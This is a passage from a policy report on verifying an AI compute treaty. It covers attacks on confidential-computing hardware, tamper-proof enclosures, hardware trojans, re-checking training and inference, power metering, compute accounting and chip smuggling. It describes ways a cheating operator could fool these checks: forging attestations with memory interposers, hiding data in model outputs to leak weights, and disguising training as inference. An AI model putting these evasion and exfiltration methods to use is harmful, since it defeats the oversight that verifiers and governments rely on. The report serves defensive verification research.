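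*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that blocks some writes to DDR5 memory, leaving the old data in place. The CPU can tell that the data it reads back is properly encrypted, but not that it is out of date. The researchers used this to forge attestations on Intel TDX. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 attacks had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

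Another attack, called Fabricked, needed no hardware. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that an operator who controls an AMD server's start-up software can prevent SEV-SNP from setting up its access controls, while the system still reports success. The attack worked every time and could forge attestations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

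The table compares the five attacks on hardware protections. Some of the costs and replies come from SecurityWeek reports and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

| Attack | Protection that failed | What the attacker needs | Vendor's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Attestation keys of Intel SGX | Interposer on DDR4 memory, about $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
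| Battering RAM (2025) | Memory of Intel SGX, attestation of AMD SEV-SNP | Interposer on DDR4 memory, under $50 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Attestation of Intel SGX and TDX, keys held inside AMD SEV-SNP | Interposer on DDR5 memory, under $1,000, and control of the operating system | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no fix planned |
| Fabricked (2026) | Memory and attestation of AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the start-up software, no physical access | AMD issued patches |
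| DDRop (2026) | Attestation of Intel TDX, with a more limited effect on AMD SEV-SNP | Brief access to fit an interposer, under $200, and software control of the server | Intel and AMD: out of scope |

"Out of scope" means that the vendor never promised to stop attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. A software update could not fix the flaw behind the TEE.fail attack. Chuang and colleagues trace it to Intel's switch to simpler encryption when it raised the amount of memory SGX could protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The simpler encryption made that increase possible but lacked protections that the earlier version had.

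### Why the owner is the hardest attacker to stop

Vendors design server TEEs for data centres and leave physical security to whoever runs the building. This is reasonable for a bank that rents from a large cloud company, which has guards and a reputation to protect. But under a treaty, the government behind the operator is the suspected cheat. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) mentions that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, which an owner already has.

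An owner can also practice an attack on identical machines and discard any it ruins, while an intruder may get only one attempt at a guarded server.

Research on proving facts about AI models often makes the same assumption as the vendors. *PAL\*M* (2026), for example, describes a way to attest to properties of large generative models, but it treats NVIDIA's H100 hardware as trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, including swapping one chip for another. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that NVIDIA does not claim Confidential Computing resists sophisticated physical tampering.

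Estimates of what an attack costs can also become outdated quickly. Before TEE.fail, researchers had put the cost of an interposer setup at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues, a few academics without the resources of an intelligence agency, built one for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. A treaty that assumed only a wealthy laboratory could defeat the chips would have overestimated the cost by a factor of roughly 170 or more.

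Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from CPUs known to be in physically secure places, and some TEE operators have begun to do this. Between rival states, both governments would have to guard these places. Security would then depend mainly on the guards and cameras, much as in designs that need no trusted chip, and the chip's security would be a backup.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

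*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding new hardware built for verification. Each AI chip and all its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small separate computer, called a guarantee processor. Data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could then sign a claim such as "this model took less than 10^24 FLOP to train" without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. The design would be open source so that every government could inspect it.

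The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking a training run above a certain size unless several governments had approved it, or disabling the chip if the owner skipped a quarterly update. Attestation alone cannot enforce rules, because it only lets a verifier check which software ran.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors afterwards that somebody opened it, while a tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors that detect a break-in as it happens and immediately erase the signing keys. The tamper-responsive kind can also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne think that evidence of tampering is enough for checking past use, but that a promise about future use requires an enclosure that can destroy the chip. Otherwise a government that no longer cares about being caught could cut the guarantee processor out and keep the chip.

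Enclosures meant to keep tools out are hard to engineer for AI chips. A current chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so coolant or air has to pass through the enclosure wall. Sealed chips are also hard to repair. If each chip had a 1% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have a slightly more than 50% chance of losing at least one. Smaller enclosures reduce that problem but need closer integration with each type of chip. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's fastest links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its memory would take 11%.

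The best enclosures protect small devices that banks and others use to store cryptographic keys. Four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under the American standard FIPS 140 when Petrie and Aarne wrote. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still conclude that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

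That unknown cost affects whether a cheat would attack the enclosures or get chips without them. At $1,000 each, defeating the enclosures on 10,000 chips would cost $10 million, which any large government could afford. At $100,000 each, it would cost $1 billion, and buying or making $30,000 chips without enclosures would be cheaper. So an enclosure doesn't have to be unbreakable. Once defeating it costs more than getting a chip without one, strengthening it further wouldn't help, because a cheat would use hidden chips instead.

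Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. One prototype measures power use. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 nobody had built the full design and tested it against physical attacks.

### Showing that someone has tampered

Ansari's argument that hardware only has to reveal tampering relies partly on laboratory attacks being slow. A state that wanted 10,000 altered chips would have to repeat the work 10,000 times, and inspectors would need to find only one of them.

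Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and inspectors take apart 300 chosen at random. If the owner has altered 100 chips, the inspectors have a 95% chance of picking at least one. If the owner has altered only one, they have a 3% chance, and with one such inspection a year they would need about 23 years to reach a 50% chance of finding it.

If the verifier accepts any genuine signature, an attacker may need to alter only one chip, because one stolen key can sign for every machine on the site. To prevent this, the verifier would have to register each chip's key in advance and expect a separate report from each chip. A cheater using 10,000 chips would then need 10,000 keys, which makes Ansari's argument much stronger.

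DDRop's interposer board takes minutes to install, and the attacker does not have to open a chip. If each server held eight AI chips and needed one board that took ten minutes to fit, ten technicians could equip 1,250 servers, containing 10,000 AI chips, in about 21 hours, with boards costing less than $250,000 in total. This estimate is rough and covers only fitting the boards, not the rest of the attack. The owner could also unplug the boards before inspectors arrived, and the unopened chips might show no damage. Seals would therefore have to cover the whole server, or at least the memory and its connections.

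Annual inspections are too infrequent to catch tampering in time. As calculated earlier, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. An owner that broke the seals the day after an inspection could complete about 30 such runs before the next one. It might also report the damaged chips as ordinary failures and scrap them, unless the agreement required it to keep every broken chip for examination.

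Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to shorten the delay. Cameras could watch the machines continuously, and each chip could send a frequent signal that all is well. Inspectors would investigate any chip that stopped signaling. The signals would be worthless if the owner had stolen the chip's key, so the enclosure would need to erase the key during a break-in. Where inspections are rare, chips therefore need tamper-responsive hardware, which is harder to build than tamper-evident hardware. Frequent inspections and constant surveillance would make simple seals much more useful, although some Cold War seals have apparently turned out to be breakable.

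### Sabotage in the factory

An owner might never need to open a chip if its maker has already built in a deliberate flaw, called a hardware trojan. The chemical sabotage mentioned earlier does this by changing the dopants, the small amounts of other elements that factories add to silicon to make transistors. Changing them in a few transistors can permanently hold those transistors' output at one value.

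In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Georg Becker and colleagues showed how such a change could weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design. Keys that should have had 128 bits of randomness could have as few as 32, leaving about four billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. The altered design still passed its built-in test and a standard set of randomness tests. A government that knew about the flaw could guess the keys of every chip in the production run and forge attestations without touching the chips.

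Becker and colleagues expected the change to escape optical inspection too, but Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues reported in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope can distinguish the dopants. The laboratory has to be looking for this kind of change, and it has to destroy the chip by stripping it down to its transistors. Inspectors can therefore examine samples this way, but not the chips that a data centre will use.

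Sampling is well suited to detecting sabotage of an entire production run, because any chip the laboratory picks will contain the flaw, although the flaw is hard to recognise among the H100's 80 billion transistors. If a factory alters only a few chips and sends them to one customer, the laboratory will probably never receive one.

This is a good reason to put the checking in a separate, simpler processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and comparing scans of randomly chosen chips with it. Another option is to use three processors from different makers and act on the majority result, so one country's sabotage could not decide the outcome. But they would also like the processor to recheck a sample of the AI chip's work. They estimate this would take about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, and a processor that powerful would be far from simple.

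### Electronics for nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with their instruments. To confirm that a container holds a warhead, they can measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Their solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that takes the measurement and shows only pass or fail. The host country worries that the instrument will leak the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show a pass.

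The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency built prototypes between 1996 and 2002, and Britain and Norway later designed one together. Neither project led to routine warhead inspections. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* an instrument they had built around a processor from 1975, the type used in the Apple II home computer. The chip's designers could not have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection, and its features are large enough to examine.

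That processor has about 3,500 transistors, and an H100 has more than 20 million times as many. Nuclear specialists made the problem manageable by choosing a task that very old electronics could handle. Such electronics could perhaps also store a key or check a signature, but they could not monitor the traffic of a modern AI chip.

### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari ranked 20 hardware-related mechanisms by readiness. The table gives examples from each level. Some mechanisms appear twice because a basic version is ready but a stronger one is not.

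| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use, export controls |
| Near term | Chip registries, software checks of chip location, attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Needs research and development | Counters of operations built into chips, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, guarantee processors, attestation that resists states, hardware off-switches |
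| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments supply their keys |

The mechanisms that work now mostly suit a government regulating its own companies. Ansari finds that a treaty would need several from the third row, which are years from use. Physical inspections, power monitoring and chip registries are important exceptions that also rate as a strong fit for treaties. A treaty could therefore begin with inspectors and records, though it would lack a technical way to confirm what the chips had computed. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret programmes may be further ahead.

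Ansari uses an earlier estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the built-in mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. Petrie and Aarne similarly estimate that built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts. Devices added to existing chips could arrive sooner, but might be easier for an attacker to disconnect.

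Governments can require new features most easily while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks that period could end as early as 2032 or last until about 2036. If work began in October 2026 and took the estimated five and a half to eight years, it would finish between spring 2032 and autumn 2034.

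## Trials of re-running and measuring workloads

Re-running random samples of declared work, as in the tap-based design, needs no special chips, so it could be ready sooner than security features built into hardware. Researchers have tested re-running on real AI models, mostly for inference. Training is harder to re-run, and re-running cannot show that the chips did no undeclared work.

### Re-running part of a training run

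Developers save checkpoints, complete copies of a model's parameters, at intervals during training so that a breakdown does not destroy weeks of work. A verifier can use them for spot checks by loading one checkpoint, training on the declared data in the declared order, and checking whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If every segment has to begin where the previous one ended, a developer who lies about the data or the length of the run must falsify at least one segment.

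Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, called proof-of-learning, in 2021, and Yonadav Shavit adapted it to arms control in 2023. Under his protocol, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the parameters in its memory, and inspectors check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips match a declared training run. The fingerprints are needed because even a perfect record of one run doesn't show what the other chips were doing.

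Spot checks still take a lot of hardware. For the earlier example run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, re-running 1% would take 1,000 H100s about four days. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of that model would fill at least 810 gigabytes, and 1,000 checkpoints at least 810 terabytes. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the re-runs in a data centre that both sides trust, which they call a tall order.

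The weak point of re-running training is the comparison of results, because a re-run rarely produces exactly the same parameters and the verifier has to accept any result within some tolerance of the declared one. According to *OVIG* (2026), attackers can exploit a generous tolerance, especially when the checkpoints are far apart. The paper proposes a newer method that compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the parameters, and bases its tolerance on how much honest runs differ across hardware. This makes the tolerance less arbitrary, but the method still needs one. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising code or data that a cheat has designed to pass a partial re-run.

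### Why identical runs differ

The main cause is the rounding mentioned earlier. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each number and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together).

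In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, put the same question to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

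A verifier that accepts these differences must also accept deliberate ones of the same size. A cheater could use this tolerance to hide messages in a model's answers, run modified software, or add undeclared requests to a batch, as Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that hidden messages could leak tens of megabits per second from a fully used cluster. At ten megabits per second, leaking a 405-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take under four days, rather than the 100 years calculated earlier for slower leaks.

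### Re-checking a model's answers

Karvonen and colleagues found a way to make the tolerance much smaller. Software normally picks each token partly at random, using numbers from a formula that starts from a known value, called a seed. If the prover and verifier use the same seed, only numerical differences remain. The verifier feeds the finished answer into its own copy of the model and scores how far each token is from the one it would have picked. Models process finished text three to five times faster than they write it, so re-checking 1% of answers would take roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the computation needed to produce them all.

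The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. For each, they generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations. When both sides used the correct set-up, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

In one of the deliberately wrong configurations, the operator claimed to run the full model but ran a version that needed less computation, with each parameter rounded to 4 bits. Someone cheating on a treaty could do this to free up computing time for something else. The method needed only 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, to tell the two versions apart almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork). A subtler shortcut, which stored some of the model's intermediate results less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

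The method did worse when the verifier had to accept several kinds of hardware. For the 30-billion-parameter model, differences between honest runs on A100 and H200 chips masked the smallest changes, such as a slight increase in the randomness of the answers. One popular software package caused differences between honest runs about as large as those from the subtler shortcut. The researchers left that package out of their main results for this model because including it would have made the tolerance too wide. Inspectors could exclude it only if the agreement dictated the software that companies may use.

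Karvonen and colleagues also tested a second method, which compares compressed records of the model's internal calculations. It can detect 4-bit rounding from two tokens, but it can't prove that the model wrote the text, because an operator could write any message, run it through the model afterwards, and submit matching records. The method is therefore good at detecting when an operator has swapped in a model that needs less compute, but poor at detecting hidden messages.

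Most of these tests involved faulty settings rather than an opponent trying to defeat the check. In the one simple attack tried, the operator adjusted the randomness of a cheaper model so that its answers looked normal on average, which passed an older test but not the new one. Honest companies would sometimes fail the check too. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed a bug that had degraded its models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed.

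### How much data a cheat could hide

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, calculated an upper limit on how much information a cheat could hide in a model's answers by any method. At each point in an answer, the verifier would accept only certain tokens. The cheat can hide nothing at a point where it would accept just one token, but where it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit.

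The trial used 500 prompts from real conversations and four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Numerical noise left only about 2% of tokens undetermined. The researchers estimated that a cheat could use less than 0.5% of the largest model's output capacity for hidden data. At that rate, a model theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days.

The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. A million checks would produce 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second.

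Even a small leak could be enough to steal a large model from a company that processes enough tokens. If 2% of tokens offer a choice between two options, a cheat can hide one bit in every 50 tokens, and would need about 160 trillion tokens to leak a 405-billion-parameter model. Google's models process about 480 trillion tokens a month, according to Joshua Clymer in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*. At that rate the theft would take ten days. It would actually take longer, because the total includes input as well as output, but perhaps not long enough to prevent the theft.

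The limit also depends on conditions that a treaty would have to create. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking computer is honest, that nobody can alter the logs, and that data has no other way out. They designed the system for a company to use when an intruder has taken over its servers. They also note that an attacker might find prompts that leave more than 2% of tokens undetermined.

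### Reproducing every bit

A verifier that could reproduce a calculation exactly would not need to tolerate any difference between its result and the original. Cankaya tested whether exact reproduction is possible with two widely used software packages, unmodified and without special settings. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as the chip type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work between chips stayed the same.

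Most of these conditions change rarely. Batch size changes constantly, but recording it takes only one extra number each time the model runs. The content of the other requests in a batch did not affect the result, except in some models with parameters stored as rounded integers, so a verifier could usually check one answer without seeing the other requests. Some software for these integer models adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so even two runs on the same chip can differ.

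Cankaya's emulator, which reproduced a four-billion-parameter model, runs on an ordinary processor. It predicted the exact results of several generations of NVIDIA chips. A verifier could therefore check a calculation without trusting an AI chip, but doing so routinely would require a much faster emulator.

Recording the conditions adds almost no overhead for the prover. An earlier approach forced chips to give the same result at every batch size, which slowed them by about 20%, though the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal slowdown with its own version. Zero-knowledge proofs are far slower. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with seven billion parameters.

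Exact checks would leave less room for errors in record-keeping. In Cankaya's tests, a major update to the software library changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%, so an honest company that logged the wrong version would fail the check. The tests cover only inference. *OVIG* points out that exact replay is hard to arrange for training because developers optimise their training systems for speed.

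Two pilot projects are moving this work onto larger systems. Amodo Design is building one, described in its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, that combines network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing has set up racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo's account, written after July 2026, gives no results from either project. Lucid's arrangement is closer to what a treaty needs, because the people looking for weaknesses did not design the system.

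### Measuring power from outside

Inspectors could look for undeclared work by measuring the machines from outside. A power meter on the supply cable is attractive because it does not depend on the operator's chips or software. Every operation uses some energy, so the total energy used sets an upper limit on how much work the chips did.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how loose that limit is. The energy an operation needs varies with the number format, the data, the chip's voltage and other things that the operator controls. A cheat can do the declared work cheaply, let the inspectors assume it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. The energy budget allows hidden work of up to:

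B = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + s

B is the hidden work as a share of what the machine could do at full speed, and h is the declared work as a share of that capacity. r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible amounts of energy used by a declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest amount used by a hidden one. The last term, s, covers uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

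Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine's capacity and each operation uses between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. If a hidden operation uses 0.5 units and s is zero, then B is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.4, so the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 40% of the machine's capacity.

In measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, hidden work could reach 116% of capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work in 8-bit arithmetic can run twice as fast as declared work in 16-bit arithmetic. This worst case combines the conditions most favourable to a cheat, which might not all occur together. But in a test, an adversarial schedule that kept total energy the same could still hide at least 41%.

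The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier had much more information and control, including the ability to re-run the declared work under the conditions it observed. Power meters are therefore useful mainly to supplement re-running. Even the 5.9% limit assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

### Telling training from inference

Another approach identifies the type of work instead of measuring the amount. Ordinary training and inference differ most clearly in their network traffic, so a training run that the operator did not disguise would be easy to detect. Clymer estimates that a server rack answering questions in text needs about 100 kilobytes per second, whereas the fast network between racks carries about 400 gigabytes per second, four million times as much.

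Kimpson and colleagues, citing tests by Rahman and Tajdari, note that classifiers that rely on readings from the chips lose accuracy when an operator disguises its work. The operator also controls the hardware that produces those readings. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would struggle to classify work by its power use if a state were trying to deceive them. They think classification might be feasible if inspectors briefly had access to the code, because they could then record what each type of work looks like at that site.

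Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic. They consider customers who disguise a large training run or split it between cloud accounts. Cloud companies already record network traffic, energy use and the hardware each customer rents, and could compare these records with each other. The study analyses possible scenarios and is not an experiment. It counts delaying the training run to three years or more as success. It also assumes that cloud companies report honestly, which a treaty could not take for granted.

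### The problem of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference even when the operator does not disguise the workload, because much of it is a kind of inference and needs little communication between chips. From outside, a cluster generating attempts at a task can look much like one serving customers.

The work counts as training only because somebody later uses the attempts to adjust a model. That step could happen elsewhere, including at a hidden site with far fewer chips. Clymer therefore doubts that restricting communication between servers would, on its own, slow reinforcement learning much.

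Re-running outputs would help detect reinforcement learning, which keeps changing the model until its outputs no longer match those of the declared one. Clymer estimates that current prototypes tolerate mismatches in about 1% of outputs, and thinks this would have to fall below 0.01%. Alternatively, inspectors could account for more than 95% of the computation, or wipe the chips' memory every few minutes to remove any undeclared model. He thinks any one of these would probably make training impractical with current methods, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it.

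These figures come from about a week's work, and Clymer knew of no prototype that met any of the three standards. He later added that he expected prototypes for some of the standards within months.

Even perfect re-runs would not catch a developer who has an approved model write text and then uses that text to train a different model. Every answer would pass the check, so inspectors would have to find the other training run.

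### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting combines these methods. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier re-runs samples of the recorded work to confirm it. The verifier then compares the confirmed work with what the chips could have done, and checks that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a violation. How well this works depends on how large a gap the verifier has to accept as measurement error.

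Take a site with 10,000 H100s where inspectors can't account for 3% of the capacity, equivalent to 300 chips. A large training run might achieve 40% of the H100's 16-bit rate of about 10^15 operations per second, and a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds:

300 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is nearly four times the 10^24 FLOP threshold at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans all training. The 300 chips would reach that threshold in about 96 days, or in about 39 days at the faster 8-bit rate used earlier in this report.

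The same percentage becomes more dangerous as the site grows, because the limit on training stays fixed:

| H100s at the site | Chips in a 3% gap | Hidden FLOP per year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Largest gap that keeps a year's hidden work below 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 2.6 years | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 96 days | 0.79% |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10 days | 0.079% |
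| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 23 hours | 0.0079% |

At any of these sites, about 79 unaccounted chips are enough to break the 10^24 FLOP limit within a year. Clymer's target of accounting for 95% of computation would leave 500 chips unaccounted for at the 10,000-chip site. That target may be good enough for an agreement meant to slow the leading developers, but not for one that bans every run above the limit.

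Power meters alone are far less precise than required. If the best result on A100s, 5.9%, also held for H100s, the operator of a 10,000-chip site could hide about 1.9 × 10^25 operations a year, nearly twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Even 3% would be hard to achieve. If the operator declares that its software uses 40% of the chips' peak speed, but the software actually reaches 41.2%, the declared work would finish in 97% of the declared time. The operator could use the remaining time for undeclared work. Its engineers will usually know the true efficiency better than the inspectors do.

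Errors across many sites may not cancel out either. Suppose a country has 100 sites with 10,000 chips each, and the verifier's estimate for each site is typically off by 3%. If the errors are random and independent, the typical error in the total is about 3,000 chips, or 0.3%. But a government that understates its efficiency at every site could free up 300 chips at each, or 30,000 in total. Whether it could use them together for one training run depends on how well training works across distant sites.

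## Records of chip sales, smuggling and location checks

Compute accounting begins with a list of chips. Inspectors can list the chips at a data centre they know about, but nobody has a list for the whole world. The nearest substitutes are estimates based on sales figures and customs records. US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, also provide evidence from a real attempt at control.

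### Counting chips by owner

The main public estimate of who owns AI chips is *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculated from Epoch's figures that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips could be traced to a particular company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

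Epoch AI mostly estimates chip sales by dividing a chip designer's revenue by an estimated average price, and nobody traced individual chips to their destinations. If a company earned $30 billion from chips that cost about $30,000 each, it sold about a million. If the true average price was $33,000, it sold about 90,000 fewer.

Epoch AI then divides the chips among buyers. NVIDIA has said that its five largest cloud customers account for slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate each customer's share. Epoch AI compares some of those shares with what the companies spend on equipment. For a few owners, it can instead estimate the number of chips from electrical capacity. The cloud company CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI adjusts that ratio for newer chip models to estimate how many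 chips came with the capacity CoreWeave added in 2025.

An untraced chip usually belongs to a company too small or too private to appear in these sources. Neoclouds, which specialise in renting out AI chips, may own most of the remaining NVIDIA hardware, and there are at least dozens of them. NVIDIA also earned 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from national AI projects outside the United States. Tesla has disclosed capacity equal to 120,000 H100s, but Epoch AI's charts include it under "Other". Most of China's share consists of chips that companies sold openly, such as Huawei's own and the slower models NVIDIA designed to meet American export rules.

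Koopmanschap and Barten still conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner, which leaves room for hidden sites. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would be 0.05% of the world total, far too small for these methods to detect. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which is more than its central estimate of all the computing power ever smuggled into China.

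Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is or who uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking just for large sites.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including what China makes itself. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China has a higher share of the number of chips, about 18%, because it relies more on slower models. The researchers used customs records, which work well here because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so most chips cross at least one border on the way to their buyers. But customs records don't identify the final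 user, and smugglers have a strong incentive to falsify them.

### How smuggling came to light

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip tracking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collected allegations from indictments and press investigations that, in total, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or were missing by the end of 2025. Courts have not yet tested most of these claims.

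The largest case involves Supermicro, an American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company that sent many of them on to China, including $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used so many servers. A visit to its premises might have revealed this.

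Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing these two figures is a simple form of compute accounting. The gap of about 50,000 chips justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show that the chips were smuggled, because some might be in storage or at another site. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

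C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data for restricted chips. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' customs records for the same trade.

| Case | Quantity | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers, about 141,000 H100-equivalents | Export officials stopped shipments to the front company, and prosecutors later brought charges |
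| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Reporters compared its imports with NVIDIA's count at its sites |
| A broker's order for a Chinese appliance company | 2,400 H100s, $120 million | Press investigation |
| Chinese universities and research institutes | At least 56 chips, $1.7 million | C4ADS found the purchases in Chinese government records |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 50 shipments, $13.4 million | C4ADS found them in trade data |
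| Server trade between Malaysia and China, 2024–25 | China recorded $3.8 billion of imports, Malaysia $0.6 billion of exports | Juniewicz compared the two records |

The Malaysian figures are suggestive, but countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods that pass through a third port. Private messages have also exposed smuggling routes to China and Russia, as Gerut (2026) describes in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

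Inspections did not always stop smuggling. The broker's order was large enough to require NVIDIA staff to visit and check that the equipment was properly installed, yet Epoch AI lists all 2,400 chips as smuggled. Much of the other evidence arrived late. The charges over the Supermicro deliveries of spring 2025 came about ten months after the deliveries, although export officials had already acted against the front company.

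### Estimating what nobody detected

Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. The first starts with the known cases, discounts those that may be false, and scales up the rest to allow for undetected ones. Epoch assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power, with a central value of 25%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate. If known cases had delivered 200,000 H100-equivalents to China, the estimate would be 250,000 at the highest rate and two million at the lowest.

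The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. For 2024, the researchers assumed roughly 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

An earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), an American think tank, covered only 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst whose work Epoch AI cites, extended it to 2025.

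| Estimate | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria, through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from known cases, through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
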